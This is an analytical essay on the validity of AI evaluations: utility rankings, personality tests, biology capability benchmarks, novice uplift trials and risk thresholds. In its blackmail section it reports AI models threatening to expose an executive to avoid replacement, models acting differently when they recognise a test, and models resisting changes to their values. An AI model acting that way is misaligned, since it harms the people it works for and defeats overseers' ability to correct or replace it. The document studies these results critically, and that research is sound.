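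This is solid evidence that one ranking can summarise a model's answers to this type of question, but not that the model wants anything. A good model's answers about which of two countries has more people would also form a consistent ranking, and larger models would probably be more consistent because they know more. A ranking of outcomes could similarly come from knowledge of what people usually consider good or bad. Mazeika and colleagues argue that the rankings reflect more than this knowledge, because the largest models chose their highest-utility option in over 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire. But the models were still only saying what they would choose.

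The most widely discussed results were exchange rates between human lives. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve

utility of saving N lives = a × ln N + b

and looked for the numbers of lives that gave two countries equal utility. If both countries have the same a, the exchange rate is e^((b₁ − b₂)/a). With a = 0.5, a gap of 1.15 between the two values of b gives a rate of 10 to 1, whereas a gap of 0.80 gives only 5 to 1. The fitted utilities run from about −3 to 3, so a fairly small error in them can halve or double the rate. According to the published figures, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

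Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison of countries with GPT-4o and two answer scales. The model again favoured some countries when it had four options and no neutral one, but when they added a fifth option, "No preference", it chose that for every pair. They concluded that the forced choice had created much of the apparent preference. Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection by noting that a model may deny such preferences when asked directly. Developers train models to treat people equally, so the neutral answer could itself be a learned response, and weak evidence of how the model behaves in other situations. There is no special reason to trust either format as a measure of the model's real values, and users who want advice on distributing aid won't ask for it in either format.

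### Changing the task around the choice

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether the utilities stay the same when the task changes. They gave five models the same kinds of choices while the models were supposedly writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and compared the results with the choices the models made when asked directly. They used 50 outcomes, and each model made 122,500 choices.

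Rankings from different tasks had an average correlation of 0.96, but this is only weak evidence of a stable value system. A list that contains both nuclear war and winning a million dollars will produce high correlations as long as the extremes stay in place. On this list, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, preventing changes to an AI's values ranked above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur when the task was a school essay, but for none of them when it was a news article or a Reddit post.

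The exchange rates also varied across the five tasks. For the typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. That figure somewhat overstates the instability, because the highest of five noisy values always exceeds the lowest. Between two tasks, the rate changed by a factor of 1.55 on average. Trhlik and colleagues computed the rates by dividing one utility by another, so outcomes with utilities near zero can produce huge changes that mean very little.

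A separate experiment on preferences between countries gives a cleaner comparison. In Llama-3.3-70B, changing the task significantly altered the choices in 37% of comparisons. Rephrasing the question did so in 10%, and changing the temperature did so in 5%, which is about the rate expected by chance. Mazeika and colleagues had checked conditions like the last two, but none in which the choice was part of a different piece of writing. All five models also favoured richer countries more when asked the bare question than they did on average across the tasks, so the bare question isn't a neutral baseline.

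### Choices and behaviour

If a model's utilities work like human desires, they should affect what it does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the forced choices with seven recent models. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of choices that hadn't been used to fit them. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post on the same study, mentions that the models again valued people unequally, for example ranking atheists and Muslims well above Christians.

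Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. In the prompt, they promised each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome that ranked either high or low in that model's utilities. Other models judged the entries without seeing the promise.

| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first version |
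|---|---|
| High-ranking outcome or low-ranking outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for greater effort or no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The 95% range for the first row is 48.7% to 53.6%, so the study found no sign that a more valued outcome led to better work. Without the other rows, someone could object that the models always write as well as they can, or that the judges can't tell good work from bad.

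The null result may partly reflect the test setup. A promise to save lives if an essay wins is hard to make believable, and many of the low-ranking outcomes also saved lives, so neither version gave the model a reason to do badly. A reader raised a similar doubt in the comments on *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, and the author acknowledged that it is tricky to keep the tasks realistic without hinting at the behaviour under study.

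Other behaviour does follow the choices. Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama, Souly and colleagues (*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, 2026) found that models' preferences matched their advice on donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed effects or none on task performance. Advice about donations resembles the original questions much more than essay writing does. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models put more weight on a partner's gains and on the environment when answering questions about preferences than when playing strategic games. A utility score therefore seems to predict behaviour mainly in situations that resemble the test.

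### Personality tests

Greg Serapio-García and colleagues made the most careful defence of personality scores, first released in 2023. Following much the same programme as Cronbach and Meehl, they gave language models two questionnaires that measure the same five traits and checked whether the results agreed with each other and with related scales, such as one for aggression. The results agreed for larger models trained to follow instructions.

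To compute correlations, however, the researchers needed many different "respondents", which they created by giving the same model 1,250 combinations of prompts, including short descriptions of imaginary people. The agreement shows that a prompt which makes a model sound extraverted on one questionnaire also does so on the other. This is good evidence of validity, but only for claims about the model together with a prompt. Serapio-García and colleagues could also raise or lower each trait by prompting, and the change carried over to social media posts the model wrote. Being able to adjust a trait with a prompt is useful to chatbot designers, but it means the trait isn't a fixed property of the model.

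Personality scores are useful for safety only if they predict behaviour. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) treats whether they do as the central question for such tests.

### A 96% blackmail rate

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments on 16 models from several companies. In the best-known one, a model handles email for a fictional company. It reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to replace it at five o'clock that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

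Each percentage comes from 100 runs, so the sampling error for 96% is only about 4 points. But all 100 runs used the same situation, so in terms of the generalisability coefficient this is a one-item test, however often the researchers repeat it. It can't show how often these models would use blackmail in other situations, or even which would use it most.

Anthropic's variations on the scenario changed the blackmail rate a great deal. No model resorted to blackmail when nobody planned to replace it and its goals fitted the company's plans. Explicit instructions against such behaviour lowered the rate, but not to zero. A month earlier, Anthropic had reported a rate of 84% for Claude Opus 4 in a related scenario where the replacement shared the model's values. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of runs where it wrote that the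 situation was real, but in 6.5% of runs where it wrote that it was being tested.

Anthropic also deliberately made the situation unusual. It limited the model's options so that the model had to choose between failing at its goal and doing harm, and it acknowledged that the emails placed the important facts unnaturally close together. These choices are reasonable in a search for a rare failure, but they mean that the percentage partly reflects how well the designers provoked that failure.

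VentureBeat's headline, by contrast, gave leading models an "up to 96% blackmail rate" against executives. The headline left out the test scenario, so the figure reads like a fact about the models. Anthropic's wording partly encouraged this reading. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces a version of the post in which Anthropic describes the models as choosing harm intentionally and after strategic reasoning. In the same text, Anthropic states that it knew of no such case in real use.

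### What an existence proof can establish

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They find that researchers in both fields attributed human traits too readily, relied heavily on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for.

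In the best-known anecdote from the ape research, a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird". Some researchers took this as a new compound word, but she may have been naming the water and the bird separately, since both were in front of her. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of his signs copied or responded to what his teachers had just signed.

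Anthropic could reply that it was looking for risks before they cause harm, not estimating a rate, and that a single run is enough to show that a model with access to email can write a blackmail threat without being asked. A company deciding whether to let a model send emails unsupervised should want to know this, even if the situation is far-fetched. The reply is sound as an argument about capability, but it would be nearly as strong if the rate were 5% instead of 96%.

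It doesn't show what the run is an example of, which was also the difficulty with Washoe. The model may have made the threat because it has a goal of self-preservation in many situations, because it was trying to complete the task in its instructions, or because it was continuing a story whose details all point to blackmail. These explanations predict different results if someone removes the instructions, adds a harmless way out or makes the affair irrelevant. The blackmail disappeared in Anthropic's control experiment, which is evidence that the conflict and the threat of replacement mattered. That result doesn't show whether the model values its own survival or has learned how such stories usually go. Summerfield and colleagues don't object to research on scheming, and they suggest ways to make it more rigorous.

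### Safety scores that track capability

Some benchmarks described as measuring "safety" may not measure a propensity separate from general capability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues gave each of dozens of models a single score for general capabilities and compared it with the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety scores correlated strongly with both the capabilities score and the amount of computing used in training. A developer could therefore train a larger model, see its "safety" score rise, and announce progress on safety without having worked on it.

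The jingle fallacy is a risk here too. TruthfulQA, for example, asks questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. A model can score higher by knowing more facts, without becoming more likely to report honestly what it knows.

A safety benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. A model that understands instructions better may cause fewer accidents, and users benefit whatever the reason. But such a benchmark can't show that safety research achieved anything beyond the general improvement in capability. If a safety score correlates at 0.9 with capability, capability accounts for 81% of its variance, and the remaining 19% includes both measurement error and any separate effect of safety work.

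Later results suggest that capability raises some propensity scores and lowers others. *Utility Engineering*, which Ren also worked on, reports that models with better scores on the exam benchmark MMLU were more opposed to gaining power by force, but also less willing to have their values changed. A composite "values" score would therefore rise or fall with capability depending on which of these questions it included. In Trhlik and colleagues' study, changes of task affected the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, the least and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the most. The smallest model might seem to have the firmest values, when it may only be less responsive to its task.

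## Biology test scores and danger thresholds

Scores on biology tests help companies decide which safeguards a model needs before release. Developers and governments fear that AI could help someone without training make a biological weapon. Nobody can safely test that directly, so they have to infer the danger from things that are easier to measure, such as how well a model answers virology questions.

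### The Virology Capabilities Test

Jasper Götting and colleagues released the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025. It covers the practical knowledge virologists use when an experiment goes wrong. According to the Center for AI Safety, whose researchers helped develop it, the test has 322 questions that combine text and images. Virologists with PhDs wrote and checked the questions, aiming for ones that a web search wouldn't answer.

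Each question comes with a list of statements, and the test-taker has to pick out all the true ones. The lists have 4 to 10 statements, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The expert virologists who provided the human baseline had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. They got 22.1% of the questions right on average, while OpenAI's o3 got 43.8%. On questions matched to each virologist's specialities, o3 did better than 94% of the virologists.

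The experts' low score partly reflects the strict scoring. If a question has five statements and someone judges each one correctly with probability p, independently of the others, they get the whole question right with probability p⁵. The experts' score of 22.1% then corresponds to judging 74% of statements correctly, and o3's 43.8% to judging 85% correctly. So o3 scored twice as high as the experts, but would have been only 11 points ahead if each statement had been scored separately.

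The human baseline also depends on which questions are used. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a newer model, gives 21.1% for experts on a subset without images. OpenAI uses a different set, of 350 virology questions, on which the average human baseline is 40%. A claim that a model is "better than experts" is therefore hard to interpret without the name of the test and the scoring rule.

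### How the result became a warning about novices

In the TIME article *Why AI models could help prevent—or cause—the next pandemic*, Chow reported that AI models now outperform virologists "in problem-solving in wet labs" (laboratories where people handle biological material). But the models had only answered written questions. The same paragraph includes a warning that non-experts could use such models to create biological weapons. The OECD's *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns* (2025) also records the result in a public database of AI incidents and hazards.

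Götting and colleagues argued more narrowly that expert-level troubleshooting of methods with dangerous uses should count as a dual-use technology, one that can serve both good and harmful ends. They recommended keeping the most sensitive of these abilities out of public AI systems. Their argument does not depend on novices already being able to use the advice. The *Beam Model Technical Report* similarly describes the test as a measure of virology knowledge relevant to risk, not of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

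A novice has to work out what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong, and then do the work by hand. The test doesn't require any of this, and its questions are already written in the technical language of experts.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance on five tasks, three of which formed a core sequence. The people who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

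Four people with language models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% range from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with models cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times. If two more people with models had finished, their group's rate would have been 7.8% and the models would have seemed to help.

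Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. They estimate that, because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

After the main analysis, the researchers chose a statistical model to combine the results from all five tasks. It estimates that people with language models are 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is an 85.5% probability that language models help at all. There are also signs of partial progress. More people in the language-model group reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and the group succeeded at one basic task about six days earlier on average.

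The participants' experience may explain why the models' good test scores didn't lead to more completed work. Models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks. People who used the models more did no better on the basic task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, while participants without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

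Hong and colleagues measured something different from the virology test, so their results don't refute it. A model can know the answer to a technical question and still be of little use to someone who doesn't know to ask it. The trial also doesn't show that models are safe. It tested models from mid-2025 and people with only four hours of training in using them, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. Concluding from the 5.2% that "language models don't help novices" would also treat a single score as a fixed property of AI systems, in this case a reassuring one.

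Some features of the trial could also make the danger look greater than it is. The laboratory was fully equipped, and participants didn't have to obtain materials. They did each task separately, so nobody carried out a whole project.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect when novices worked on biology problems at a computer. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with language models scored 27.7%, novices with only the internet scored 5.1%, and experts averaged 22.2%. The table also includes two similar tests, one on pathogens that infect humans and one on molecular biology.

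| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular biology | not stated | 25.3% | 32.5% |

The paper describes novices with models as "4.16× more accurate" across all eight sets of tasks. This figure is an odds ratio, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Starting from a success rate of 5%, an odds ratio of 4.16 gives about 18%, or 3.6 times as many correct answers. Starting from 50%, it gives 81%, or only 1.6 times as many.

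Only ten people, none with a scientific background, took the written tests, though each worked on many questions over two months. They alternated between working with and without models, which helps rule out differences in ability between the groups. The experts had no language models, so the comparison doesn't show that a novice with a model matches an expert with one.

The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of the novices who used them. The novices therefore missed some of the help the models could have given, even when they only had to choose statements from a list. On one long virology task, novices with models did no better than novices without them (53.4% against 58.2%). Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because everyone had received the key scientific paper in advance.

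### Why the studies don't form a chain

It is tempting to combine these studies into one argument. Models know more than virologists, novices with models beat virologists on the test, and so novices with models can do a virologist's work. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why such arguments can fail even if each study is sound. He writes the principle as

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

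Here Warr(C) means that the evidence for an inference C is good enough for its intended use, and C₂ ∘ C₁ means drawing inference C₁ and then starting C₂ from its conclusion. The evidence can be good enough for each inference but not for the two together.

Reynolds first checks whether the studies meet. The conclusion of one has to concern the same object, cases, conditions, outcome and period as the starting point of the next, or somebody has to supply evidence that the difference doesn't matter. His own example comes from legal research, but the check is easy to apply to biology:

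| | Virology test | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Object | a model alone | a novice with a choice of models |
| Cases | written questions | five laboratory tasks |
| Conditions | questions prepared by experts | eight weeks without guidance |
| Outcome | all true statements identified | core sequence completed |
| Period | models available by April 2025 | models available from June to August 2025 |

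All five entries differ. Zhang and colleagues' study partly connects the trial to the virology test, because it studies novices using models, as the trial did, and scores them on that test. But its outcome is a test score, and nobody measured whether the novices who scored higher also did better in a laboratory.

Studies can also measure connected steps and still not support the conclusion drawn from combining them. Suppose a weaker model makes 40 mistakes in 100 answers and a novice catches three quarters of them, which leaves 10. A stronger model makes only 20 mistakes, but they are more plausible, so the novice catches only a quarter of them, which leaves 15. The model with the better test score therefore gives the novice worse results. Someone who knew only the average share of mistakes novices catch across both models would have predicted the opposite.

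To find out whether a model's test score predicts how much it helps people in the laboratory, researchers would have to give different groups different models and compare the groups' success. Hong and colleagues' trial can't show whether a higher-scoring model helps more, because everyone in the language-model group could use all the models.

The full argument from a test score to a danger threshold has five steps, and the evidence gets weaker along the way:

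| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model answers hard virology questions | Direct, from the test |
| It helps novices to answer such questions | Direct, but from ten people |
| It helps novices to complete laboratory work | Direct, but inconclusive |
| It raises the risk of a serious attack | No direct evidence in these studies |
| The risk is high enough to require special safeguards | A decision that also depends on values |

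The fourth claim depends on things that no test of a model covers, such as how many people want to carry out an attack and what else would stop them.

### OpenAI's "High" label

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model's biological capability as "High" if the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. In July 2025 the company gave this rating to ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run programs. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the system met the definition. OpenAI called the rating precautionary and said its earlier models had been close enough to the threshold that several small improvements together could have taken the new system over it.

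The evidence in the system card was mixed:

| Evaluation | Result for ChatGPT agent | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | no higher than earlier models | above the average baseline (40%) |
| Open questions about laboratory protocols | highest of the models tested | below the median expert (42%) |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | no exact figure in the text | above the 80th-percentile expert (63%), below the expert consensus (80%) |
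| Ten hard biology questions | 4 right, compared with 1.5 for o3 | none |

On the virology questions, even GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored above the human baseline. If beating that baseline were enough for a "High" rating, GPT-4o should have received one too. For the last row, the testers had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong and that required searching the literature. The new system's clear gain there is good evidence that it was better at searching, but not that it knew more biology in general.

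OpenAI also asked seven biosecurity specialists to spend three to five hours each with a version that didn't refuse requests. They thought it could help people with laboratory experience a great deal, but that inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgement. They said some of its mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months.

So no single score produced the label, and OpenAI used judgement to fill the gaps between the steps. Five days later Semafor's headline, *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025), presented the rating as a finding, although the article began with the more careful "might raise". In August OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same rating in almost the same words, again without definitive evidence.

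### The case for drawing a line anyway

A company that is only 60% sure a model is dangerous still has to decide whether to release it with a safeguard, and waiting for better evidence is also a decision. ChatGPT agent came out while Hong and colleagues' trial was still running, and the results appeared seven months later. Only an attack would provide direct evidence for the fourth step in the argument.

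The two possible mistakes also differ greatly in how much harm they do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that safeguards cause 1 unit of inconvenience and would prevent an expected loss of 1,000 units if the model could help novices. They are worth having whenever the probability that the model can help novices exceeds 0.1%. A company can therefore be right to call a model "High" while believing that it probably doesn't meet the definition. One OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2025) called it "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such safeguards, while conceding that nobody could say for sure what the model enabled. NTI's *Risky Business*, an assessment by a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends this precautionary approach to other developers.

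For the same reason, the precautionary label isn't a measurement. It should change when the possible harm grows or safeguards become cheaper, even if the model stays the same, whereas a thermometer reading doesn't change when fever becomes more dangerous. Two companies with identical evidence could also reasonably choose different labels.

Precaution also has drawbacks. Safeguards can block legitimate researchers who ask about the same methods an attacker would. If every new model gets the label because the last one had it, the label no longer distinguishes between models. People may also conclude that a model without the label is safe, when the developer may only have lacked the evidence to apply it.

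Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns help with known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with novel ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not reached CB-2. This is more informative than a single label because it distinguishes between kinds of help. But the CB-2 judgement rests on incomplete evidence and doesn't prove that the model would be useless for designing a new weapon.

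### A threshold in law

The European Union's AI Act creates a similar legal status. Under Article 51, a general-purpose AI model has "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

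The European Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. The Annex sets no threshold for benchmark results.

A limit on computing is easy to apply and reliable, since two auditors with the same records should reach the same answer. It is less valid as a measure of danger, because a model just below the limit may be as dangerous as one just above it, and better tools can make a model more capable after training without adding to the computing counted. The Act partly allows for this by letting a developer argue that its model doesn't present systemic risks despite exceeding the limit, and by letting the Commission change the limit as technology develops.

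The definition of high-impact capabilities is also relative to the best models. As those models improve, an older model may no longer match them. Its legal status could then change even though its capabilities, and any danger they pose, stay the same.

### When to revisit a label

Reynolds recommends that evaluators state in advance which changes would reopen a conclusion, and that they retest only the steps affected. For a biology label, one obvious example is a change in the system's tools. ChatGPT agent differed from o3 mainly in what it could look up and do. Outside testers from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, found it better than o3 at tasks that depended on combining several sources, but about equal on others.

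As with o3 on ARC-AGI, the system people use may differ from the one evaluators tested. ChatGPT agent apparently changed while SecureBio was testing it. It stopped carrying out long searches and began answering after about 15 seconds, and it then scored below o3 on two of the tests. A company that based its label on those results would have underestimated the system that users later received.

Changes to safeguards should reopen the fourth step, not the first. OpenAI tested versions that didn't refuse requests, to learn what the model could do if the safeguards failed. Stronger refusals would leave that capability unchanged but could reduce the risk to the public. Evidence that safeguards are weak should also reopen the fourth step. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants with models reported no difficulty getting past them. If a company publishes a model's weights, it can no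 longer rely on safeguards that run on its own servers.

New evidence about people should also count, whether it supports the label or weakens it. A larger trial with current models might find a clear benefit for novices, giving the precautionary label direct support. If the trial ruled out all but a small benefit, the company would have a reason to relax the label for novices using that model, but not for trained biologists or for the next model.
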